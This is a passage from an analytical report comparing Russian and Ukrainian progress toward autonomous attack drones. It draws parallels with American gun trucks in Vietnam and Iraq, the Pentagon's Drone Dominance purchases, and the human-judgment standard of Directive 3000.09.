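Ukrainian units noticed abrupt changes in Russian tactics. Rubicon's pilots became better at intercepting heavy bomber drones, and hunted the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drone crews depend on. These gains came from skill, coordination and a better choice of targets, and none required software to select a target. Rubicon's record is therefore evidence about how fast methods spread, but it provides little evidence about autonomy.

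In December 2024, defence minister Andrei Belousov announced a separate military branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, which was established in 2025 with Rubicon as its leading formation. A military academy may follow in 2027. The state-backed Voin Center, which gives schoolchildren and students initial military training, teaches drone flying and planned a course for future operators of the new branch. Russia has changed its recruiting, training and command structure to use drones in large numbers, whereas fitting a guidance module to a drone takes little reorganisation.

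The workshops stayed open throughout. Belousov has said he is fully satisfied with "garage-level development and assembly" of drones and jammers. The ministry centralised its training and its best crews but left much of the design work to others.

### What examined drones reveal

Russian manufacturers advertised AI in the Lancet from 2023, but Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* found no real confirmation beyond promotional videos and Russian media reports. The best later evidence is an interview in which a Lancet operator described switching on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, sells for civilian drones that inspect energy infrastructure and look for fires. The software provides terminal guidance after a ground station picks the target and sends the Lancet coordinates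 and images. ZALA has publicised a Lancet strike on a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told Bondar that the flight path looked as if a person was steering.

The Molniya's guidance is simpler. Once the operator locks on to a target, the software follows a moving object that stands out against its background, even if the link fails. It does not classify the object, so it would follow a bus as readily as an armoured vehicle. The only safeguard is the operator's choice of target. Some newer versions may be more capable. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser on military technology, reported in July 2026 that Russia had begun adding AI to ordinary Molniyas, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). The Molniya that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia that month may have been one of these newer versions.

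The V2U is the strongest candidate for a Russian autonomous weapon in repeated use. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms for 40 to 60 kilometres. Its wreckage contains an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a compact computer suited to running neural networks, and its software reportedly includes YOLOv5, an open-source network that finds objects in images. Drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 also had LTE modems, which connect through mobile phone networks, so an operator could have watched or redirected them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link.

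The missing modem is consistent with either a person choosing the target before launch or the software selecting it on arrival. The recognition software makes the second more likely, and Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

Bondar's most vivid example is weaker evidence than the wreckage. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route when they came upon a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar takes this as evidence that software chose the target, but drones examined over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have intervened. She also suggests that the drones keep formation by recognising marks painted on each other's wings, though she says she cannot confirm this.

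Other researchers have been more cautious. In June 2025, before the V2Us without modems turned up, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that drones with machine-learning functions still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), published by the French institute Ifri, still found that people kept control of lethal decisions in the war. This is probably true of the great majority of drones on both sides, though the V2U may be an exception.

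### Geran drones and the attack on Kyiv

The Geran drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities began as copies of Iran's Shahed. Newer models have jet engines, and UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* reports that Russia makes 3,000 Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones a month, about two and a half years after the first tests. Meduza's *Russia is wearing down Kyiv’s air defenses with near-daily drone attacks* (2026) reports that Russia has used jet drones against Kyiv by day as well as by night since late August 2026.

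A drone that navigates by images stays on course when satellite signals are jammed, but it still flies to a place that a person picked before launch. Reports about these drones often treat navigation without satellites as if the drone were choosing its target. The drone carries stored pictures of the ground along its route, and software corrects its course by matching them to photographs from its camera. American Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s, as the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026) note in their study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a warning from Beskrestnov that Gerans now do the same. *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026) describes a similar system on the Geran-5, though Ukrainian officials had not confirmed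 it.

Choosing targets is a separate step. Frontliner reports that the first Shahed confirmed to carry a camera, an AI module and radio control appeared on 19 June 2025. Frontliner also describes the 2026 Geran-4 as detecting and striking targets by itself. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that the guidance runs on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. In July, Beskrestnov still called the full automation of Shaheds "only a matter of time".

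Five months later Beskrestnov said it had reached Kyiv. On 2 December 2026 jet drones hit the capital in daylight, damaging the National Opera House, the German Embassy and four apartment buildings. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) counts 29 drones and nine dead, while Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) gives 35 drones and ten dead. Beskrestnov said one Ukrainian jamming system blocked the drones' satellite navigation and another cut their radio control, so they had only their own guidance and struck "essentially 'anywhere'".

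Beskrestnov inferred this from the scattered pattern of hits. Software that picks targets badly would produce such a pattern, but so would a program that dives at whatever is below once the links fail, or air defences that knock drones off course. Other Ukrainian officials thought the hits were deliberate. Kyrylo Budanov, who heads President Zelensky's office, accused Russia of openly targeting the embassies of Ukraine's partners, according to vlasti.net's summary of a Financial Times report. Both men could be right if Russian planners chose the district and let the software choose the building, in which case the drones were autonomous weapons released over a crowded city centre. Examining the wreckage could help settle the question.

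The analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, argues that Russia uses Ukrainian cities as a test range. In his view, daytime attacks help Russia calibrate camera guidance, and videos that residents post online show where the drones landed. Daytime attacks also disrupt ordinary life, so their timing alone does not prove that Russia is running tests.

Russia has published no binding rule that requires a person to confirm such attacks. By December 2026, this governance lag had lasted 19 months, counted from the reported V2U attack of May 2025. The only law in preparation, a draft on AI that the government released for discussion in March 2026, would not end the lag because it exempts defence and security. If Russia adopts it, it will probably take effect in September 2027.

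### Which side was first

| Step | Ukraine | Russia | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Firms began work soon after the 2022 invasion | Unconfirmed claims for the Lancet in 2023 | Unclear |
| Guidance in large-scale use | March 2024, by a manufacturer's account | During 2024 | Probably Ukraine, by months at most |
| Fibre-optic drones in large numbers | After Russia | 2024 | Russia |
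| Separate drone branch | 2024 | Announced December 2024, formed 2025 | Ukraine |
| Attack in which software reportedly chose the target | Mid-2024, in one test near Bakhmut | May 2025, with the V2U | Ukraine, if the maker's account is true |
| Repeated use of drones that probably choose targets | None that Ukraine acknowledges | From 2025, with the V2U | Russia |

The claims became public in a different order from the events they describe. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U as autonomous in June 2025, a year before Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about the Bakhmut test. If the ambiguous reports of Ukrainian strikes without human approval in 2023 are true, Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons began earlier still.

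Ukraine was probably first to try most forms of autonomy, but Russia seems to have gone further in using software that selects targets. That lead may reflect Ukraine's restraint more than Russia's technical ability. Small Wars Journal notes that Ukraine officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets on their own, while Bondar finds that Russia kept developing the V2U despite the civilians it killed.

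### Five explanations for the same drones

The V2U, the Shahed with an AI module and the Geran that navigates by images all appeared after Rubicon was created in August 2024. This counts against the claim that decentralisation was the main cause of autonomy in Russia, since progress should then have slowed. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the ministry never closed the workshops. The Geran is the better counterexample because frontline volunteers did not design it. Its airframe came from Iran, and Russia builds it in large numbers at the Alabuga plant.

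Its guidance may have come from firms and institutes. According to the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, a co-founder of the drone maker Albatros told the defence ministry in 2023 about talks with Stanislav Ashmanov's team on a guidance system for FPV drones. Dmitry Gavrilov, of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, spoke in 2022 about drone cameras and navigation without GPS, and later appeared on patents for automatically recognising military equipment. Bondar names no maker for the V2U, so it is not evidence either way.

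Jamming fits the timing better. Both armies adopted terminal guidance widely in 2024, when radio links were failing on both sides, and the V2U's designers removed a modem that jammers could have attacked. Jamming also helps explain which drones each side automated. Ukraine's guidance modules carry FPV drones through the last few hundred metres, where portable Russian jammers work, while Russia automated long-range drones that had to cross jamming around cities. But jamming alone does not force an army to automate. In 2024 Russia also avoided jamming by steering drones through fibre-optic cable.

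A shortage of soldiers is Ukraine's main reason to automate, but it explains less in Russia's case, because Russia has more people and yet appears to have gone further in removing the operator. But Russia lacks skilled people. Its government expects to need a million specialists in uncrewed aircraft by 2030, and a recruit with three weeks' training is unlikely to be a good pilot, so software that replaces a pilot's skill is valuable to its army.

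Commercial chips and free software made this possible. Bondar counted 705 parts relevant to AI among components recovered from Russian drones. US companies made about 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory. Chinese companies made under 9 percent of all the parts, although many Western chips reach Russia through China and Hong Kong. Her count includes every processor that could support AI, so it indicates what Russia can obtain, not how many drones use AI. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers also build on open-source vision software. Shared parts can explain why two very different organisations produced similar drones, but most armies could buy the same parts and have not fielded such weapons in a war.

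Copying between the enemies makes every date in the comparison harder to interpret. Ukraine followed Russia in using fibre-optic drones, and Russia followed Ukraine in creating a drone branch. Each side can also study the cameras, computers and sometimes software in the other's unexploded drones. If Russia reached a step six months after Ukraine, it may have needed that time to invent the same thing, or it may have spent most of it waiting for something worth copying. In the second case, Ukraine's workshops would also have sped up Russia's work on autonomous drones, so a comparison of the two countries would understate what decentralisation contributed.

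Comparing Russia and Ukraine cannot separate the effects of five possible causes. Jamming and cheap chips affect both armies, so they can explain what the two have in common but hardly any difference between them. The armies differ in organisation, manpower and tolerance for civilian deaths, so any gap could come from any of these. The Geran shows that a weapon can gain autonomous functions without starting in a frontline workshop. Estimating how many months the workshops saved would take comparisons within each army. For example, Rubicon's instructors arrived in different sectors at different times, so a researcher with unit records could check whether guided drones became common sooner where the instructors had set up a school.

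## American gun trucks in Vietnam and Iraq

Russia and Ukraine cannot yet know which of their soldiers' inventions their armies will keep once the fighting ends, but American gun trucks offer some evidence. A gun truck is a cargo truck that soldiers have armoured and armed to protect a supply convoy. Transport units in Vietnam built them from 1967, and the army stripped or scrapped almost all of them when it left. In 2003, soldiers in Iraq began fixing scrap metal to their unarmoured vehicles to protect themselves from roadside bombs.

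### An ambush on Route 19

In 1967 the army's 8th Transportation Group made one supply run a day along Route 19, from Qui Nhon on the coast to Pleiku, 110 miles inland. *Convoy Ambush Case Studies* (Killblane, 2006) describes an ambush on 2 September, when 90 trucks were driving back escorted by only two armed jeeps. A North Vietnamese company opened fire near the An Khe Pass at dusk. Under standing procedure, drivers were supposed to stop, take cover and shoot back, but most had never learned it, and the attackers wanted them to stop. In ten minutes the attackers killed seven men, wounded 17 and destroyed or damaged 30 vehicles.

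The regional commander sent tanks and armoured carriers to guard bridges and culverts along the road, but they could not take up positions in the mountain passes, where ambushes were most likely. Military police escorts were few and, according to HistoryNet, did not regard escorting trucks as their main job, so the truck units had to protect themselves.

That summer, before the ambush, Lieutenant Colonel Melvin Wolfe had suggested experimenting with gun trucks. Another battalion commander, Philip Smiley, had built sandbag pillboxes on the backs of two trucks, but neither was in the convoy. Steel plate that the units had ordered over the summer arrived just after the ambush, and within weeks each company had converted some of the 2½-ton trucks it used for administrative errands into gun trucks. Battalion commanders ordered the work, and company commanders picked the crews and left the design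 to them.

The gun truck counts as bottom-up innovation because it began in the units that needed it, even though to drivers it came from their superiors. The army's laboratories and procurement offices had no part in it.

Each gun truck carried a driver, a sergeant with a grenade launcher and two machine gunners standing in an armoured box. The group's new procedures called for one gun truck for every ten cargo trucks, and crews were to drive to the flank of an ambush and return fire. The procedures came a few weeks before the first fight, on 24 November, so the governance lag was negative. They covered how crews should use the weapon but set no legal limits on it.

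The materials were cheap because the army already owned the trucks and guns. The main burden was the extra soldiers needed. If each cargo truck had one driver, adding a four-man gun truck for every ten cargo trucks raised the number of soldiers on a run by 40 percent. Companies also tried a truck with four linked heavy machine guns, but soon gave it up because they couldn't spare the crew of six it needed.

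### How much the gun trucks helped

| Attack | Convoy and escort | American losses | Reported enemy losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 1967 | 90 trucks; two gun jeeps | 7 killed, 17 wounded; 30 vehicles destroyed or damaged | None |
| 24 November 1967 | 58 cargo trucks; six gun trucks, three gun jeeps | 2 killed, 17 wounded; 14 trucks damaged | 41 killed, 4 captured |
| 4 December 1967 | 69 cargo trucks; six gun trucks, four gun jeeps | 1 killed, 6 wounded; one gun truck destroyed, five vehicles slightly damaged | 13 killed, 1 captured |
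| 30 January 1968 | 80 cargo trucks; seven gun trucks, eight gun jeeps, three trucks with four linked guns | 2 slightly injured; one tractor and trailer damaged | None found |

American losses fell, but the gun trucks were only one of several changes. After September, drivers kept their trucks 100 metres apart. Killblane estimates that at that distance the first ambush would have caught ten trucks instead of 37. Engineers also cleared the jungle back from the road, and convoys stopped travelling late in the day. In November the enemy damaged four of the six gun trucks, and the survivors held on until tanks arrived. The gun trucks clearly made attacks more dangerous for the enemy, but the figures don't show how much of the fall in losses was due to them rather than to spacing or tanks.

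Both sides kept adapting. The North Vietnamese laid mines across the road to stop the lead truck, and on 25 January they attacked one convoy twice within about 500 yards, possibly using the first attack to draw the gun trucks away. Crews replaced their light machine guns with .50 calibre ones, which penetrate better, and three guns per truck became standard. Some trucks carried miniguns, according to the Pennsylvania Military Museum's *Armor and Ammo There is Never Enough*. Some of these may have come from helicopter pilots the truckers had befriended.

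### Why almost none survived

Units eventually converted an estimated 300 to 400 trucks, according to Military Wiki. The practice spread because truck companies shared roads and commanders and could see what worked. An army survey found that convoy methods in Vietnam varied from unit to unit and included techniques missing from the field manuals.

The gun trucks were supposed to be temporary, until V-100 armoured cars could replace them, but the Transportation Corps never received enough V-100s, according to Military Wiki. Crews kept their gun trucks until American involvement in the war ended in 1973. The army then removed the armour and weapons, and returned most of the trucks to carrying cargo or scrapped them. The only surviving original is now in the army's transport museum in Virginia. A photograph that Uglyranger, in *Eve of Destruction*, posted to a forum for military vehicle collectors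 shows it on its way to the port on 11 June 1971.

Reusing the trucks made sense, because a peacetime army needs cargo space more than convoy escorts. The army lost more by keeping no standard design, no trained crews and few records. Killblane, the Transportation Corps' historian, had to rely heavily on interviews because the army had written down few good accounts of the ambushes. In June 2003, when American convoys in Iraq were already coming under attack, he interviewed two of the drivers from the September 1967 ambush.

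### From scrap metal to official kits

The Humvee, the army's standard light vehicle, was meant for use behind the front, and most Humvees had canvas roofs and plastic windows. Government Executive's *Armor All* (2005) reports that the army had only 235 armoured ones in Iraq in the first months of the war. By September 2003 soldiers were piling sandbags against the doors, hanging flak vests over the windows and searching scrap heaps for steel to make what they called "hillbilly armor".

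The army began its official response almost as early. An eight-member team at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland had 30 days to find a cheap way to protect thousands of Humvees. The team chose plates and reinforced doors that soldiers could bolt on in four to six hours with tools they already had. In September Major Dan Rusin drove four prototype doors to the headquarters of General Paul Kern, who ran the army's supply command. Kern remembered his own soldiers in Vietnam hanging chain-link fence on their vehicles, and sent a colonel to Iraq with one of the doors. Commanders there asked how soon they could have full kits. Rusin had the first 40 kits built before anyone had written formal requirements, and they were in Iraq by the end of October.

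Kern's support shows that a lesson an army neglects can survive through someone who was there and later holds a senior post. That depends on luck, and within a few more years no Vietnam veterans would have been in uniform.

Mass production took much longer. The army approved 1,000 kits in December 2003, raised the total over eight orders, and finished the last of nearly 13,000 in April 2005. Fred Smith, an official of the army's in-house factories, said six months would have been enough had he known the total from the start. A kit for a four-door Humvee cost between $9,500 and $10,500, so the whole run cost at most about $137 million before shipping and fitting. Even so, money was the bottleneck, because each new order had to wait for funds.

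Trucks followed the same pattern. *Defense Logistics* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the army called for 3,780 truck armour kits in November 2003 and had fitted them all 18 months later. Meanwhile, units cut their own plates from local steel. GAO also found that army headquarters had set the first requirements five months before units in the region formally submitted theirs. So in Iraq headquarters saw the need early but was slow to meet it. The soldiers' scrap armour protected them while they waited, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it shaped the design of the kits.

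The gun truck returned as an official project in December 2003, when the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began developing a modern version of the Vietnam concept on a five-ton truck. Headquarters Marine Corps' *Up-armored 'gun trucks' save service members' lives In Iraq* (2005) reports that 31 were in Iraq by May 2005, 17 months later. Truck companies in 1967 had needed only weeks to field theirs, but the newer trucks also had to survive buried explosives. They had two layers of steel, ballistic fibreglass and armoured-glass shields. One crew survived a bomb that wrecked its truck, and soldiers moved the armour to another truck.

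The services then made armour part of vehicle procurement. The army planned to have 10,000 new factory-armoured Humvees by June 2005. GAO found that the Marine Corps went from temporary plates to better kits on 1,438 trucks, and then to armour built into the body of its seven-ton trucks. By 2008 soldiers could turn an ordinary truck into a gun truck within hours, and StrategyPage's *Instant Gun Trucks, No Waiting* (2008) predicted that the next generation of vehicles would accept armour kits more easily. Building mounting points into trucks preserves the lesson better than a manual does, because the trucks also reach units whose officers have never heard of An Khe.

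The adoption of armour did not prove that it was the right remedy. Government Executive's *New style of war key to success in Iraq* (2007) describes four years in which Humvees got heavier and casualties rose. Andrew Krepinevich, an advocate of counterinsurgency, said the army had "very little to show for it" and should have put its troops among the population. Insurgents were also building bigger bombs, so the rising casualties do not show that the armour failed. But a fix that soldiers demand and Congress pays for can distract from changing how the army fights.

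### What makes a fix official, and what makes an army forget it

The political scientist Nina Kollars argues that front-line soldiers drive change in war because no army can fully anticipate an enemy who is changing too. She compared the gun trucks in Vietnam and Iraq and concluded that soldiers built networks to solve the problem. How ideas, resources and skills move through such a network may affect whether the army formally adopts the result.

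The two wars fit this argument. In Vietnam, ideas and materials passed between truck companies, neighbouring artillery units and friendly pilots. These contacts were enough to equip the convoys, so there was no urgent need for a factory at home. In Iraq, soldiers' concerns also reached senior leaders and Congress. Rusin reached Kern, a National Guardsman challenged the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, in front of other troops, and the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on armour lists a photograph of a 4th Infantry Division gun truck among its exhibits. Congress could then press the army and find money for kits. But two cases cannot prove the point, and the wars differed in other ways. Roadside bombs were the leading cause of death among American troops in Iraq, which gave politicians a much stronger reason to act.

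A simpler explanation for the forgetting is that no one was responsible for convoy security. The military police had other duties, and the Transportation Corps existed to deliver cargo. An officer could not build a career on gun trucks, so after the war no one had a reason to defend their funding. During the Iraq war, the Marine Corps also did not formally assign convoy security to any unit.

Writing a lesson down does not solve this. GAO found that the army had not made full use of truck armour requirements it approved in 1996, which covered similar threats and most of the same trucks as in 2003. In Mershon Center's *Mansoor on military leadership*, the historian Peter Mansoor, who commanded a brigade in Iraq, says that doctrine can capture many lessons but that the judgement of experienced leaders is harder to keep. In War on the Rocks' *Lessons Observed on Lessons Observed*, Jason Fritz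 recalls calling the Center for Army Lessons Learned in 2007, before his brigade left for Iraq. It offered him everything it had, but he could not say what he needed because the brigade did not yet know where it was going.

Kollars has also studied a possible remedy in two programmes, the Army Warfighting Assessment and the Marine Corps' Sea Dragon 2025, which let soldiers try out new systems in peacetime exercises. The soldiers identify where current equipment and organisation fall short of what future systems require, and work out tactics for those systems. Such exercises can keep soldiers in the habit of inventing, but they will reveal only the problems that someone thinks to stage. Before September 1967, for example, nobody on Route 19 was practising for a large ambush, because there had not been one.

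### How far the parallel with drones goes

The gun truck needed little money and little reorganisation, and Horowitz's theory predicts that such innovations spread fast and widely. The gun truck did so within one army in one war, and then disappeared. Its low cost made it as easy to discard as to adopt, which the theory does not cover.

Drone software spreads more easily than gun trucks did, because a firm can copy a recognition program onto thousands of drones for almost nothing, whereas every truck needed its own steel, guns and crew. But recognition models need constant retraining, while a steel plate that stopped a bullet in 1967 would still have stopped it in 2003. If an army stopped collecting and labelling footage at a ceasefire, its program would work less well each year.

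Unlike the gun trucks, Ukraine's drones also have an industry with a stake in their survival. No company sold gun trucks in 1973. Hundreds of Ukrainian manufacturers will want customers after the war and can keep designs and skilled workers in peacetime, or take them abroad, even if the army loses interest.

The parallel between gun trucks and autonomous weapons is weakest on law. Gunners on Route 19 chose what to shoot at, as gunners always had, and officers did not need legal advice before approving the trucks. The quick adoption of gun trucks in 1967 therefore doesn't show how quickly an army would approve a weapon that selects its own targets. If a unit adopted such a weapon informally and the army later discarded it as casually as it did the gun trucks, investigators might have little to examine.

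## The US military's attempt to copy Ukraine's drones

The American army threw away the gun trucks that its own drivers had built, and it now has to adopt small attack drones, which another country's soldiers invented. Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers built their first FPV drones in 2022, and the Pentagon placed its first large order for such drones about four years later. A lack of money does not explain the delay. The Pentagon plans to spend about $1 billion on small attack drones over two years, while the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the defence budget request for 2027 alone at $1,073 billion. The military's difficulty in copying Ukraine is more likely to come from its organisation or its rules.

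### From Replicator to Drone Dominance

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator programme in August 2023. She wanted to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset the size of China's forces. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described immense technical and personnel challenges. Replicator borrowed Ukraine's idea of cheap weapons in large numbers, but senior officials chose the weapons. No published count shows that the programme reached its target.

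The next push also came from the top but gave units more say. President Trump signed an executive order on drones in June 2025, and in July the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo on "drone dominance". In it he allowed colonels and Navy captains to buy and test small drones themselves, and told the services to treat the smallest ones as consumables, like ammunition. PureSource News quotes a passage in which Hegseth blamed "red tape" for leaving American units without such drones.

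Large purchases followed under the Drone Dominance Program. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025) describes a plan for four competitions, called Gauntlets, each with fewer companies, larger orders and lower prices than the last. Military operators fly the competing drones, and the Pentagon buys from the companies that score best. By June 2026, the Pentagon had lowered some of its aims.

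| | Plan in 2025 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Drones over the whole programme | More than 300,000 | More than 200,000 |
| Price per drone | $5,000, falling to $2,300 | $5,000, falling to about $3,000 |
| First order | 30,000 | 22,320 on the programme's tracker |
| Delivered from the first order | All by July 2026 | 13,440 by 25 August 2026 |
| Second order | Larger than the first | About 60,000 planned |

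Published figures for the first order differ. Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026) reported 20,000 drones from ten companies, while officials cite the planned 30,000. The Pentagon promised extra orders to companies that delivered early, so it may have held back some of the difference for those orders.

Deliveries were late whichever figure is right. The contracts called for half the drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half, but fewer than 3,000 had shipped by June. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) reports that 60 percent had arrived by late August, more than five months after the competition ended, and that only three of the eleven companies had finished. If Ukraine built about 4 million drones in 2025, it took little more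 than a day, on average, to build as many as the Pentagon had received.

### Cheap drones without cheap parts

Inside Unmanned Systems traces the delay mainly to a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from buying drones with Chinese components, and Western firms make too few of the motors, batteries, chips, sensors and speed controllers that an FPV drone needs. Ukraine and Russia buy these parts cheaply from China. The ban has a clear military purpose, because the supply would stop at once in a war with China.

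The programme's managers knew about the shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade manufacturers to expand. The government is also lending $800 million to Performance Drone Works, an Alabama company, to make components, and the army is trying to set up its own production through a project called SkyFoundry. The late deliveries may be a result of building an industry. But even if the price falls to $3,000, an American drone will cost nearly seven times as much as the guided Ukrainian model that sells for about $450.

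This complicates Horowitz's theory of adoption. He measures financial intensity partly by the extent to which civilian industry already makes an innovation's parts, which suggests that a given weapon is equally hard for every military to adopt. But an FPV drone is cheap for an army that can order parts from Chinese hobby suppliers and much more expensive for one that cannot. America's allies will face the same problem if they impose similar bans.

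### What the Pentagon copied and what it did not

The Pentagon copied the airframe most directly, sometimes by hiring its developers. Skycutter, a Ukrainian-British partnership, scored highest in the first Gauntlet. Ukrainian Defense Drones, an American offshoot of a Ukrainian mass producer, delivered its full order of 2,000 drones. Perennial Autonomy, a company linked to Eric Schmidt, has a Pentagon contract worth up to $500 million that covers the Bumblebee, the drone Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade flies.

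The Pentagon also copied part of how Ukraine buys drones. Commanders can buy small drones for their own units, and the soldiers who fly them help decide which companies win. A public leaderboard makes firms compete, as Ukraine's rankings and marketplace do.

Ukrainian workshops adapt to Russian jamming every week. This is harder to copy, because a test range in Colorado cannot reproduce an enemy who changes frequencies to defeat the drones just used against it. Owen West (2026), who until autumn 2026 directed the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office for buying commercial technology, told the Senate that winning companies would work with frontline testing units and improve their drones in weekly or monthly cycles. The published schedule, however, leaves about six months between Gauntlets.

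The competitions seem to improve the drones. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that only 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometres in the first Gauntlet, while all 11 models tested at long range reached 15 kilometres in the second. Operators flew 1,858 sorties in the second round. Comparing the two range results overstates the improvement, because the first counts drones and the second counts models, but companies clearly learned something between February and August.

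The US military has also not adopted Ukraine's tolerance of failure. The Ukrainians put up with the failed guidance kits of 2024 and with drone contracts that broke procurement rules. A country fighting for survival can accept such waste more easily than one whose drones mostly go to training grounds. At the end of August, all the drones that Skycutter, Ukrainian Defense Drones and ModalAI had delivered were still awaiting inspection. The inspectors may have found faults, or the drones may have been waiting for paperwork.

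American forces moved faster where enemy drones threatened them. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sent more than 25,000 systems to the Middle East in under a year, for about $782 million. More than 24,000 were counter-drone systems, and only about 1,300 were long-range attack drones. Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) adds that the first American squadron of one-way attack drones deployed to the region in December 2025. These counts are hard to compare with the FPV order because the term "counter-drone system" covers many kinds of equipment. They still suggest that the Pentagon can buy quickly when its own troops are in danger, particularly when the equipment protects existing units without changing how they fight.

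The real test of organisational capital is whether the services can change how they fight. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth put one manager in charge of uncrewed systems in July 2026. On 30 September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be led by a four-star officer and bring together the services' scattered drone projects. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo also set 4 December 2026 as the date for directing the services on career fields in robotics. These careers may matter more than the headquarters, because they would give drone operators the kind of promotion path that Rosen linked to successful peacetime innovation and that gun-truck crews never had.

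The Senate Appropriations Committee criticised the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in American training and doctrine. A squad that receives ten FPV drones also needs a pilot, time to practise, and an officer who knows when to use a drone instead of artillery. The Pentagon publishes delivery numbers for its drones but no comparable numbers for pilots, practice time or officer training.

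European forces have tried another way of learning from Ukraine. In February 2025 NATO and Ukraine opened a joint centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, to turn lessons from the war into training. The British companies with access to Avengers Labs, Ukraine's platform for training recognition software, get some of the feedback that the Gauntlets lack, but it is used to improve their software, not to train British soldiers.

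### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American military had a rule on autonomous weapons long before it had cheap drones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012. The directive preceded the reported Ukrainian attack near Bakhmut by more than eleven years, so the American governance lag is negative. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, but *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) stresses that its core remained unchanged.

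The directive sorts weapons by what an operator has decided before the attack.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Extra senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Attacks only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator selected | A drone with terminal guidance, such as the TFL-1 | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and attacks targets while an operator can step in and stop it | An automatic gun defending a ship against missiles | Not for defending crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack |
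| Autonomous | Selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator | The drones reportedly used near Bakhmut | Yes, with narrow exceptions |

Senior officials conduct the extra review twice, once before formal development and again before the weapon reaches troops. They check that its makers have tested it realistically, that lawyers have examined it and that it will behave as commanders expect, even against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt an operator for instructions. The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense.

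The directive does not ban any type of weapon, though Lawfare describes a widespread misperception, inside and outside the Pentagon, that it does. The senior review also applies to fewer weapons than critics and supporters often assume. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that it does not cover uncrewed aircraft just because they are uncrewed, or a loitering munition that waits for the right moment to strike a target a person chose. The FPV drones in the Gauntlets would therefore need no senior review if their pilots choose the targets, even if software flies the last 500 metres.

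The directive requires all these weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". American officials have often said that this means a human in the loop. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) disputes this, stating that the Pentagon has never had such a policy. A commander can exercise judgement before the attack, when deciding which weapon to use, where, for how long and against what. Unlike a rule requiring human approval of each attack, the American standard therefore allows a person to launch a weapon that will find its targets later.

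How much judgement is appropriate depends on the situation. Tan (2026) recalls in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague for that reason. An automatic gun on a warship has seconds to stop a missile over open sea, so a sailor's decision to switch it on may be enough. A drone hunting vehicles near a village would need tighter limits, because software may mistake a civilian van for a military one. By this standard, an American commander might even have approved the Bakhmut attack if tests had shown what the drones would strike and no civilians had been in the area.

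The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reads the standard more strictly, as requiring that commanders and operators be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon. Jamming makes drones without a radio link attractive, but such a drone could not meet a requirement that operators be able to override it at every moment. It could still meet the directive's requirement to stop if it leaves the intended area or runs out of time.

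Britain and NATO use similarly flexible wording. The Cove quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". On paper, European forces are therefore not clearly stricter than the Americans, although the British defence ministry also uses the phrase "meaningful human control".

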